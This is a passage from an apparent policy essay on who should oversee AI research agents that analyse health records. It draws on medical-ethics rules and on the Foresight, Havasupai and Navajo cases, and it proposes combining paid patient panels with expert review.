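In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for using AI to develop medicines, the first of which is "human-centric by design". pharmaphorum's *EMA and FDA agree 'principles' for AI in drug development* lists others, including expertise from several disciplines, tests of how people and the AI work together, and plain-language information for users and patients. The article describes the tests as a requirement, but FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* presents all ten principles as things developers "can consider". Patients may receive information under these principles, which is one of the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

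Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, researchers should engage with participants and their communities before, during and after a study, and enable them to share their priorities and take part in its design. The declaration doesn't give communities a vote, and it uses "should" for these duties but "must" for ethics committees. The committees must include at least one member of the general public and must have the right to suspend research or withdraw their approval.

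ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on running clinical trials (January 2025), advises sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to consider input from patients when they plan it. This is a weak duty to consult, since a sponsor could consider the input and change nothing. A sponsor may also appoint an independent committee of experts to examine the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The recommendation does not bind the sponsor, although the sponsor would need a good reason to continue a trial that the committee considered unsafe.

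### The US rule on ethics boards

The US federal rule on ethics boards gives laypeople a vote. Each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. One person can fill both roles. The board can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present and a majority of those attending agree. If the board refuses, the institution's leaders can't overrule it.

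The board therefore has a veto, but its lay member has only one vote. On a board of five, that vote decides the outcome only when the other four are evenly split.

| Rule | What reviewers can do | What patients or the public get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reverse an output or halt the system | Nothing |
| US and European AI principles | Follow voluntary good practice | Information |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Refuse or suspend a study, as an ethics committee | A duty to engage them, and at least one seat on the committee |
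| ICH E6(R3) | Recommend stopping a trial, as a monitoring committee | A weak duty to consult |
| US ethics-board rule | Refuse or suspend a study, as a board | At least one vote |

None of these rules gives a patient group or community a veto, although individuals can usually refuse to join a trial or leave one.

Research on existing records often goes ahead without even a lay member's vote. The US rule generally doesn't require board review when researchers use existing records from which they can't readily identify anyone, and the Declaration of Helsinki covers data only if it is identifiable. A US hospital could remove the names from its 40,000 kidney records and run the agent without any lay member seeing the plan.

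### How much lay members influence ethics boards

Having a vote doesn't guarantee much influence over the discussion. Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded board meetings at US academic medical centres for a 2012 study and found that community members contributed less to discussions of research plans than other members did. In a study published the same year, the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 people who ran or sat on such boards. The interviewees valued community members' help in making consent forms readable, but some community members struggled with the science, and boards were unsure whom these members were supposed to represent.

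Lay members can speak less and still have influence, because one good question can change a decision. But neither study measured how often a board would have decided differently without its lay members. Clearer consent forms are useful, but the kidney project might not need consent forms. The decisions that matter there are about whose records to use and what to measure, and lay members may feel least able to challenge a scientist on these.

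### How Foresight gained approval

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced Foresight, a generative AI model that predicts patients' future medical events. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* says the model could help find early interventions that save lives. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered about 57 million people in England and more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions. Foresight is not an AI research agent, but an agent that analysed the same records would raise the same question about who may approve their use.

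Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), whose records the health service had begun collecting in 2020 for COVID-19 research. *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the approval process. The health service signed one data-sharing agreement with a group of universities. Independent advisers reviewed that agreement several times but did not review individual projects. A group representing GPs also advised on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. A committee run by the universities' own research programme, which included a health service representative, then approved each project.

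NHS England's case study also credits members of the public with helping to approve and shape the research. The campaign group medConfidential, in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), quotes a launch announcement that described one public contributor as having been "involved in reviewing and approving this project". This is nominally a larger role than most patient panels get. But the public contributors worked within the programme that wanted the project to go ahead, and their involvement did not reassure the people who later objected.

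### Why NHS England paused it

A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners raised the objection. Digital Health News reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that the committee's members hadn't known anyone was using the COVID-19 data to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 and asked its data protection officer to review the project.

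NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement. Both sides could be right, because the group last gave advice in July 2021, according to the minister's dates, and medConfidential says Foresight started in 2023. GPs had been consulted about a programme of COVID-19 research, but apparently not about its use for Foresight.

NHS England also stressed security. The data and the model stayed inside a protected computer system, and staff checked any results before they could leave. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* quotes Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, as worrying that researchers were using the data "beyond its scope". Neither good security nor an accurate model can resolve that objection, because it is about what researchers chose to do with the data.

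It is harder to say whether Foresight went beyond the agreed purpose. Its official title described a model of what happened to patients "across the COVID-19 pandemic". NHS England's case study lists uses beyond COVID-19 research as a future aim, which implies that the existing work was within the limit. But the launch publicity was about predicting illness in general. Privacy is also disputed. Researchers called the records de-identified, but medConfidential points out that the regulator still counts such records as personal data if names have only been replaced with codes. For example, the birth dates of a woman's three children might be enough to identify her.

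A review of other projects in the same programme suggests that the purpose limit was a real problem. In June 2025 NHS England sent the last eight proposals to its Advisory Group for Data, which includes lay advisers. The group's minutes (2025) show that it supported four. A majority of members did not support the other four, mostly because COVID-19 wasn't central enough to those proposals. In its complaint to the regulator, medConfidential says that most of the projects failed, but the minutes show an even split.

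The consortium had been reviewing the same proposals under its own process, and the body further from the researchers applied the limit more strictly. One lay adviser attended, but the minutes don't record how each member voted. The group's lay members vote on its recommendations, but a senior NHS England official makes the decision.

### Where Foresight stands now

Foresight's future was still unsettled more than a year after the pause. The Advisory Group for Data's minutes for August 2025 record that it received an update in a confidential session. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of the information when someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about the model. NHS England's case study lists the project as "currently paused", but the page dates from July 2025.

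The latest account comes from medConfidential, a critic. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the researchers released a preprint in 2026 without any results from the model, because they had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. According to the group, nobody has submitted the project for approval since, and the investigation report does not appear to be public. So the public can't tell whether NHS England found a breach or what the researchers would have to change to resume.

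Of the 71 projects the minister listed under the same agreement, only Foresight was on hold, while nine were complete and 61 were still using data. NHS England also barred the researchers from starting new projects under the agreement, according to the Advisory Group for Data's minutes of 5 June.

### Who had the power in practice

The doctors' committee had no formal veto over Foresight, but NHS England agreed to its request. The request carried weight because each GP practice is legally responsible for its patients' records and decides how to share them, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. Doctors who lost trust in the health service could make future data sharing difficult. AIDS activists had similar leverage over drug trials in the 1980s.

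Patients had much less power to stop or redirect the project. They could keep their GP record out of the COVID-19 collection by opting out at their practice, if they knew about it. According to medConfidential, the health service did not apply the separate national opt-out because of an exception for the pandemic. Patients could not refuse the AI model and still contribute their records to other COVID-19 research.

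The doctors' leverage may not last. Ali describes a proposal to move control of GP records from practices to politicians. medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026) says ministers have already directed the health service to let UK Biobank, a large research database, use GP data from the pandemic collection, and GPs had no choice. If that account is right, doctors could get one project paused but couldn't stop a minister from authorising another use of the same data.

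### The Havasupai dispute

The Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, had high rates of diabetes and wanted to know why. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from more than 200 members. The consent form mentioned behavioural and medical disorders in general, but many people believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples to the Americas. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins.

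Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, found out in 2003 during a student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and later sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining blood. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the consent had been valid.

The tribe could refuse new research from the day it learned what had happened, but it couldn't undo papers already in print. Individual consent also didn't address all of the harm, because a study of a tribe's origins or rates of mental illness affects every member, including those who never gave blood. An AI agent could cause similar harm by searching de-identified health records for differences between ethnic groups and publishing a misleading finding about one of them, without identifying a single person.

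### The CARE principles and the Navajo Nation

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for using data about Indigenous peoples. The earlier FAIR principles encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE addresses who should benefit from sharing the data and who may decide how it is used. The CARE principles aren't law, so a community needs some other authority to enforce them.

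The Navajo Nation, whose reservation covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, can veto research on people there even if a university has approved it. It has run its own research review board since 1996, and researchers need the board's approval to study people on its land. In 2002 the Nation also stopped all genetic research there, partly because it feared that outsiders would misuse the samples.

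A community with the power to refuse research can also set conditions or reconsider a refusal, and the Navajo Nation has done both. By 2017, as a cancer centre was about to open on the reservation, the Nation's leaders had begun to reconsider its ban on genetic research. In 2019 the Nation and the US National Institutes of Health agreed on terms for giving a national research programme data from a study of Navajo mothers and children.

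But the board is most effective when researchers have to ask the Nation for data, and AI research agents mostly work with existing data. If a Navajo patient visits a hospital in Phoenix, for example, the hospital keeps a record of the visit, and that record could end up in a de-identified dataset that an AI company buys.

### The case against community vetoes

Critics of community vetoes worry about delay. Suppose a drug that the kidney agent identified would keep 200 people a year off dialysis. If a panel took three months to decide and all other work had to wait, about 50 people would miss the benefit. But most candidates fail, and if only one in ten works, the expected number falls to about five. The panel could also meet while the team sought money and ethical approval, in which case its review might add no delay. Foresight's pause has been far longer than three months, although much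 of that time reflects an unpublished investigation rather than a slow community vote.

A refusal can also harm people who had no part in it. Twelve panel members might reject a study that most of the 40,000 patients would welcome, and future patients are not represented on the panel. The community that refuses may suffer too. NHS England argues that data on a whole population lets researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets overlook. If members of a minority withdraw their records, a model may work worse for them. A ban on genetic research protects the Navajo Nation from misuse but means doctors know less about inherited disease among its people.

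The third worry is that a small group could use the veto for its own ends. A rival researcher might influence a panel, or a confident member might dominate it. Foresight partly supports the critics' worry, because the doctors who stopped it were defending their own control of the records as well as patients' trust, and nobody asked a representative sample of the 57 million people what they wanted.

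### The reply

Supporters of a patient veto can answer that several bodies can already veto medical research. A funder can refuse to pay, a hospital can refuse to share its data, and a US ethics board can block a study without being overruled by its institution. These bodies are also small, unelected, and sometimes slow. If they can still hold a veto, those traits alone aren't a reason to deny one to a patient panel. Critics would have to show that patients are more likely than these bodies to misuse a veto.

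A mistaken refusal is also often easier to correct than a mistaken approval. The kidney team could return next year with a better plan. But a company can't easily remove one person's data from a model it has already trained, and the Havasupai couldn't withdraw a published claim about their ancestors. This is a good reason for caution when the harm would be permanent, but a weaker one when patients are dying of the disease being studied, because some could die during a year's delay.

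The reply is strongest when a community refuses the use of its own data. The Navajo Nation has an elected government, and its refusal doesn't stop anyone from studying genetics elsewhere. Kidney patients have no such government, so a panel that blocked the hospital's study would be deciding for thousands of people who never chose the panel. That makes the *Lancet* viewpoint's proposal to let communities suspend harmful AI systems easier to defend for a tribe than for a loosely defined group of patients.

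For such a group, a limited veto may be easier to justify than a general one. Patients could be allowed to refuse a new use of their records, as with Foresight, but not to reject a statistical method. They could also be required to give reasons and decide by a deadline. These limits would reduce the risk of capture and delay but give the institution more ways to get around a refusal, for instance by describing a new use as an old one.

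### What would settle the question

NHS England could settle part of the argument about Foresight by publishing its data protection review. Its advisers did not support four projects, and it could also disclose whether officials approved these unchanged or the researchers revised or dropped them. That would show whether the group's advice had little effect or worked almost like a veto.

To measure lay influence, ethics boards could ask each member to record a private judgement before a meeting. Researchers would then count how often the final decision moved towards the lay view in cases where lay and scientific members had disagreed. They should include applications that raise questions about the use of data, since people already accept that lay members influence consent forms.

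Measuring the effect of a veto would require an experiment. A health data service could send every application to the same patient panel, choose at random whether the panel's refusal is binding or advisory, and tell applicants which applies at the start. If applicants facing a binding decision changed their plans more, the difference would be due to the panel's veto power. The service would also record how long each decision took. It would need about 140 applications in each group to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 15% one.

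To test for capture, several hundred randomly chosen patients would read a mix of applications the panel had refused or approved, without knowing which were which. If the patients would have allowed most of the refused projects, the panel would not be representing their views. Following the refused projects for several years would show whether they were improved and resubmitted, moved to another hospital or abandoned.

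Such results might persuade someone who supports vetoes because they expect vetoes to improve research, but would matter less to someone who thinks a community is entitled to refuse even a useful study, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that would work. For that person, the remaining question is which groups are enough like a single community to refuse on behalf of all their members.

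## What a participatory design would need in practice

Patients who can refuse a use of their records still have little say in a project if the research team has already chosen the outcome measure or if nobody explains what the agent will do. A hospital that wants to share decisions with patients has to settle these matters before the agent starts.

Two existing documents help. The UK Public Involvement Standards Development Partnership's *UK Standards for Public Involvement in Research* (2019) lists questions for research teams under six headings, from inclusive opportunities to governance. CMSS, an association of US medical societies, and the long COVID group Patient-Led Research Collaborative (PLRC) produced the *Patient-Led Research Scorecards* (2023), which rate a partnership from −2 (no collaboration) to +2 (ideal) on matters such as pay, shared decisions and patients' part in the analysis.

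The table draws on both documents, and on the evidence about reviewers, to set out what each kind of oversight needs.

| | Participatory design | Supervisory review |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A written list of choices that patients make | A written list of steps that need an expert's approval |
| Disagreement | A rule for who prevails, and a default if a deadline passes | Authority to reject work over the project leader's objection |
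| Selection | People with the condition, including those who rarely reach the hospital | Reviewers with different expertise, at least one with no stake in the paper |
| Information | The options and their consequences in plain language | The data, code, analysis plan and run log |
| Training and pay | Paid meetings, preparation and training, plus travel and care costs | Protected hours, and training in how agents fail |
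| Timing | Before the team applies for data, and before anyone sees results | After each step that later steps depend on |
| Technical advice | A statistician who answers to the patients | A second expert from another field |
| Public record | Each request, the response and the reason | Each error, its correction and who approved it |
| Measurement | Whether decisions changed, and whether other patients prefer the new version | The share of planted errors that reviewers find |

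### Decisions and disputes

The list of decisions reserved for patients should be short, because each one can delay the project. The kidney team could reserve five: the research question, the permitted uses of the records, the outcome measure, the smallest benefit worth having, and whether a trial goes ahead. Each depends partly on what patients value. Experts can choose the statistical model, because that choice is mostly independent of patients' values.

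One question in the UK Standards is whether public voices are "heard, valued and respected in decision making". A team could honestly answer yes and still overrule its panel every time. HSCNI's *UK Standards for Public Involvement*, a summary from Northern Ireland, describes the standards as a tool for reflection, "not designed as rules". The scorecards are stricter. Even a middling score of 0 requires both sides to agree how they will make major decisions and to sign a document with consequences for breaking it. For a higher score, the researchers must defer to the patient group. That is a lot to ask for an unelected panel, so the kidney hospital might reasonably aim for 0 on most decisions.

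The signed document could settle the most likely disputes in advance. If the panel and the team disagree about the outcome measure, the team would report both measures and treat the panel's choice as the main one. If they disagree about a new use of the records, that use would not go ahead.

The hospital also needs a default for when the panel misses a deadline. If silence always meant approval, the team could benefit from sending papers late, but if it always meant refusal, members could block a project by not turning up. A sensible compromise is to let the agent continue with work that the team can throw away, but not let the hospital release data to a company.

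### Finding, informing and paying the panel

Smith and colleagues held a workshop on AI exercise programmes with seven people, all of whom were middle-aged or older, were well educated, and had professional careers. Others had withdrawn because their symptoms flared up. One participant suggested recruiting in general practice waiting rooms. The kidney team could go to the dialysis unit, where patients spend hours at a time in a chair and may be too tired to attend a meeting elsewhere.

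People who rarely get to the hospital are harder to find, and local groups that know them should be paid for their help. *Rewards recognition policy*, a UK payment policy, supports paying charities and community groups at least £100 an hour for putting researchers in touch with their members.

Panel members then need information they can use. Before their diabetes workshop, Abejirinde and colleagues held three online briefings for the six patients and carers who had shown interest. At the workshop, everyone wrote down ideas in silence before the discussion, which made it harder for senior professionals to steer the discussion. The kidney panel could receive a two-page sheet for each decision. The sheet on the outcome measure might show that 38,000 records contain filtration rate, 36,000 show whether the person has started dialysis, and none show whether the person can work.

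Patients and members of the public who contribute to research often receive no training or pay. *The extent, quality and impact of patient and public involvement*, which examined documents from 200 UK primary care projects and surveyed 191 researchers, found that few projects offered contributors training and some never carried out the involvement they had funding for. *Patient and public involvement in health research in Norway* found that most researchers had not budgeted for involvement and about a third of contributors received no compensation.

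The usual UK rates for patient participation are modest. The Medical Research Council's *Guidance on payment for public partners* sets £27.50 an hour or £165 a day, equivalent to what it pays its own committee members. PIRU's *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026), from a policy research unit, gives £27.50 an hour for training and £35 for taking part in research. On the scorecards, a project that pays patients less than the market rate for their expertise scores −2. By that standard, £27.50 an hour might be fair for one member but far too low for another who is a statistician.

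Payment can also cause problems for the people a panel most needs. The MRC warns that it may affect state benefits and that some recipients may need permission before doing paid activity. A kidney patient who is too ill to work, for example, should get this advice before the first meeting.

### Timing, advice and records

A partnership can score 0 for responsiveness on the scorecards even if researchers invite comments only after the work has begun. That leaves plenty of time for changes in a five-year study, but an AI agent may have finished by then. The kidney panel should therefore choose the outcome before the team applies for data. Otherwise its members will learn, as AI-Multiply's did, that the records can't show what they care about.

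Panel members also need a way to check what the team tells them. If the team says the records can't support a request, most patients can't tell whether that is true or whether the request is merely inconvenient. A statistician working for the panel could look at the data and tell them.

The public record should include refusals as well as changes. Smith and colleagues' panel also checks the AI-written minutes of its meetings, so a summary is less likely to leave out somebody's point.

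The UK Standards suggest involving the public in deciding how to assess impact, so the kidney panel could decide at the start which changes would count as success. A panel's approval alone is hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues' panel asked for no changes to the design in the draft grant, perhaps because the workshop had already dealt with the problems or because members saw little they could alter. A hospital could check whether a panel raises problems by occasionally giving it a plan with a known weakness, after telling members that it does this. Reviewers should get the same kind of test, with planted coding errors.

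### An overnight analysis and a monthly panel

If Smith and colleagues' project wins funding, its panel will meet online once a month and comment on documents within five days. The kidney agent might finish its analysis in an evening, but making four decisions, one at each monthly meeting, would take at least three months.

The delay hardly matters for a single project, since getting access to data or running a trial can take years. The main difficulty is volume. A hospital that ran 200 analyses a year and brought five decisions on each to its panel would need the panel to make 1,000 decisions a year, or more than 80 at each monthly meeting. Expert review has the same problem. If a proper review takes 80 hours, reviewing 200 analyses would take 16,000 hours, the work of about nine full-time reviewers.

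One answer is for patients to set standing rules. The kidney panel might forbid using the records to price insurance, and require every study to report results separately for people over 75. Software could enforce some of these rules immediately. But the panel gives up its judgement on cases nobody foresaw, and whoever decides whether a project fits the rules gains power. The dispute over Foresight was partly about whether a general prediction model counted as COVID-19 research.

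The hospital could instead bring only a few decisions to the panel, such as new uses of data and proposals for trials. Patients would then have no say in the exploratory work that determines what the panel sees. For example, an agent that ranks drugs by filtration rate will discard a drug that only relieves itching, so the panel will never hear of it.

Random audits suit large numbers of similar studies. Suppose ten of the 200 analyses break the panel's rules and the panel audits 20 at random. It has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one violation, but on average it will find only one of the ten. Audits therefore don't prevent violations directly, though they may discourage them if finding one leads to a wider search.

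A right to recall results lets patients withdraw a finding without slowing the agent's work. This right works well only until the finding leaves the hospital. After that, other teams may have built on the finding, and a retraction won't reach everyone who read it, as the Havasupai found. The hospital would do better to hold each result until the panel's next meeting, which delays it by up to a month.

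These arrangements are proposals that lack trial evidence, but they can offset one another's weaknesses. Standing rules could apply to every analysis, with audits to check that staff apply them honestly. The panel itself would decide on trials and new uses of data, and the hospital would hold results until the panel had met.

The agent's speed can also help patients. Between meetings, it could count how many records contain each possible outcome and test several versions of the plan on simulated patient data. Members would see what they could learn from each choice without seeing real results, which might otherwise influence their decision.

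### Simulated patients

A simulated patient panel could work as fast as the agent. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) describes Panelyze, which uses language models to invent patients and write their discussion of a research proposal. Panelyze keeps the group's make-up within 10% of census figures, and researchers can edit each invented patient. Another model then scores the proposal against the UK Standards.

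In the team's only published case, Panelyze assessed a ten-year heart trial. The invented patients pointed out that clinic visits would cost some people wages, and that "clopidogrel" is a less familiar name than "aspirin". The trial scored 79 out of 100, with its lowest mark for governance because the proposal had no patient advisory group.

Steele and colleagues want simulated panels to supplement real ones. They report considerable agreement between the two in early comparisons that they haven't yet published, although each raised topics the other missed.

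Three involvement professionals and a member of the public replied in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026). They call it a category error to treat generated text as a substitute for experience. They fear that institutions short of money will use such tools to avoid meeting the people who are hardest to reach, and that researchers will lose what they learn from disagreement. They support using AI for translation, captions and similar help. In their checklist, they advise researchers to ask at least one person with relevant experience whenever a question could be answered from experience.

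Their paper is an opinion piece, but studies of simulated people support part of it. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people on questionnaires about symptoms such as depression and anxiety. On a depression questionnaire, models playing patients answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, compared with 10–15% for real people with the same total scores. The models tended to report a moderate amount of nearly every symptom, while real people had some symptoms badly and others not at all. Giving a model a real person's symptoms to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation. A simulated kidney panel might consist of twelve typical patients, although one reason to convene a panel is to hear from unusual ones.

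Simulations may also be least accurate for the people who most need to be heard. In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 99 members of the public and four models about the notes patients take home from hospital. The models matched people better on factual questions than on how clear the notes seemed. On the factual questions, all four matched people with degrees more closely than people without. They also chose "I don't know" too rarely, so a hospital that tested its leaflets only on simulated readers could overlook confusion.

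A more ambitious method is to build a "digital twin" of a person from their earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins were no more accurate than simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and income.

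The twins did better on group averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the truth as the average from ten real people, so a hospital could do better by asking 50 randomly chosen patients.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites a more favourable result, in which digital twins based on long interviews reproduced people's survey answers 86% as well as the people did themselves when asked again. In the paper's own tests, twins matched some average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Newer models and more background information did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers needed to ask.

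None of these experiments tested a panel debating a research plan, and simulations may improve. But even a perfect simulation would address only one of the three arguments for participation, the one about what patients know. It couldn't give patients a say, because real patients would have decided nothing. It also couldn't hold the hospital to account, because staff could edit the simulated patients and rerun the discussion until they liked the answer. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that replacing people in this way risks "creating an illusion of human involvement".

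The kidney team could reasonably rehearse with a simulated panel, for instance to find confusing sentences before the real members see a document. The team should tell the members it has done so, and never count the simulated panel's output as a decision.

### The completed kidney project

Suppose the hospital sets up a panel of twelve people. Four are on dialysis, six have earlier-stage kidney disease and two are carers. Three joined through local charities. The table shows who decides what.

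| Step | Patients decide | Experts decide | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to look first for slower disease or relief from symptoms | Whether the records can answer it | Whether earlier studies already have |
| Data | Which uses of the records to allow | How to treat missing entries and unclear dates | The number of patients left after each step |
| Outcome | Which measure matters most | Which measures are reliable enough | How many records contain each one |
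| Analysis | Which groups need separate results | The plan, the comparison group and the code | Reruns, locked records and the eye-drop comparison |
| Interpretation | The smallest benefit worth having | How strong a claim the evidence supports | Whether cited papers exist and figures match the log |
| Next step | Whether to support a trial, and of which drug | Whether the trial is safe and well designed | Nothing |

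The panel meets in January to discuss the question and the data. In February, before anyone has seen a result, it chooses the outcome, the groups and the smallest worthwhile benefit. The experts approve the plan, the agent runs overnight, and a specialist and a statistician review the code and the log over the next few weeks. The panel discusses the findings in March and decides in April whether to support a trial. The trial goes ahead only if the panel and the experts both agree.

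The costs below are illustrative. Members' pay is £110 for a two-hour meeting and two hours' preparation, based on the rate at ARC EoE, a research collaboration in the east of England. The facilitator's fee of £500 a meeting is based on a patient group described in *Science for tomorrow's neurosurgery*. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve members, four meetings with preparation | 192 | £5,280 |
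| Four hours' training for each member | 48 | £1,320 |
| Independent facilitator | 16 | £2,000 |
| Help from community groups | 10 | £1,000 |
| Statistician who advises the panel | 24 | £1,800 |
| Travel, interpreters and care | – | £1,600 |
| Involvement staff for six months | 390 | £10,000 |
| **Participatory design** | **680** | **£23,000** |
| Specialist and statistician reviewing the work | 80 | £6,400 |
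| Setting up automatic checks | 20 | £1,600 |
| **Supervisory review** | **100** | **£8,000** |

Staff time is the largest cost, and budgets often omit it. The neurosurgery group planned to spend £12,100 over three years, none of it on staff time. For projects above £250,000, *Patient and public involvement in research* (De Simoni, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) recommends a fifth of a research fellow's time and a fifth of an administrator's. The 390 hours here are based on that recommendation.

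*A Costing Template* (Vasquez, Bailey and Prudon, 2025) reports that an Australian dementia board cost AUD150,229 to design, set up, run for a year and evaluate. Board members accounted for only 5% of the hours, and none of those spent on design or evaluation. Running the board accounted for 19% of the cost, so a permanent panel should be much cheaper per project than a new one each time. De Simoni and colleagues' asthma centre shares a group of more than 100 patients and carers among many studies. In two years it contributed to 27 grant applications and helped 18 doctoral students.

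The panel would cost £23,000, far more than running the agent. It would be good value if it stopped the hospital from testing a drug that patients won't take, but not if it approved every plan unchanged.

### One coding error and one badly chosen outcome

Suppose the plan starts counting time for each person on the day they first take the drug, and on a matching date for a similar patient who doesn't take it. The agent's code instead starts counting at diagnosis for everyone, which brings back the two built-in years. The agent then reports that the drug delays dialysis by two years, although it does nothing.

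With a participatory design alone, the panel would probably approve a trial, because its members had agreed that a six-month delay would be worthwhile and the reported delay is two years. A member might mention that doctors don't prescribe the drug until about two years after diagnosis, which could lead someone to the error, but the hospital can't rely on that. The panel's statistician would find the error only by reading the code, which would be supervisory review.

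Supervisory review offers two good chances to catch the error. The statistician can compare the start date in the code with the plan, and software can run the eye-drop comparison. The automatic comparison may be safer, since reviewers often miss serious errors even when they have the code.

Suppose the code is right but the outcome measure is badly chosen, as with the drug that slows the fall in filtration rate but leaves people too tired to work. With supervisory review alone, the experts approve filtration rate as a reliable measure, and the hospital uses it in the trial too. Participants stop taking the drug, and nobody records why. A thoughtful specialist might have foreseen the problem, but checking the analysis wouldn't have revealed it.

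In a participatory design, the panel reviews the outcome measure in February. Several members say that they would rather stay well enough to work than gain a few months before dialysis. The records contain nothing about work, so the panel accepts filtration rate for the search on the condition that any trial also measures tiredness and ability to work, and that the panel sees those results before the trial expands. The search still can't detect the problem, but the trial will reveal it early. This depends on who is on the panel, because twelve retired people might not have mentioned work.

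### Combining the two

The hospital needs both kinds of oversight. The main danger is that it will relax one because it has the other. A press release might cite the panel's support as evidence that a finding is sound, or a statistician's approval as evidence that patients want the drug.

The experts would sign a statement that the methods support the claim, and the patient panel would sign one accepting the question, the uses of the data and the outcome. The paper would print both statements, and neither group could sign for the other. If the panel couldn't meet, its decisions would wait or follow the agreed default. If the statistician were ill, the panel couldn't release the result on its own, even if it wanted to.

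A change by one group may also undo the other's decision. If the statistician finds that too few records contain the chosen outcome, the panel should choose the replacement. If the panel asks for separate results for people with diabetes, the statistician should check that the data include enough of them. Some choices need both groups' judgment, such as how much missing data to tolerate in order to include people who rarely see a doctor. The groups should discuss those together, with the panel's statistician present.

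The expert reviewers and the patient panel could each assume that the other is being careful. Testing them separately, by planting coding errors for the reviewers and weak plans for the panel, would show whether either group had stopped paying attention.

Members of each group should still be free to raise concerns outside their own responsibilities, and the other group should have to answer in writing. A specialist who suspects that a drug causes exhaustion could then alert the patient panel, and a patient who mentions that doctors prescribe the drug late could tell the person reading the code directly.
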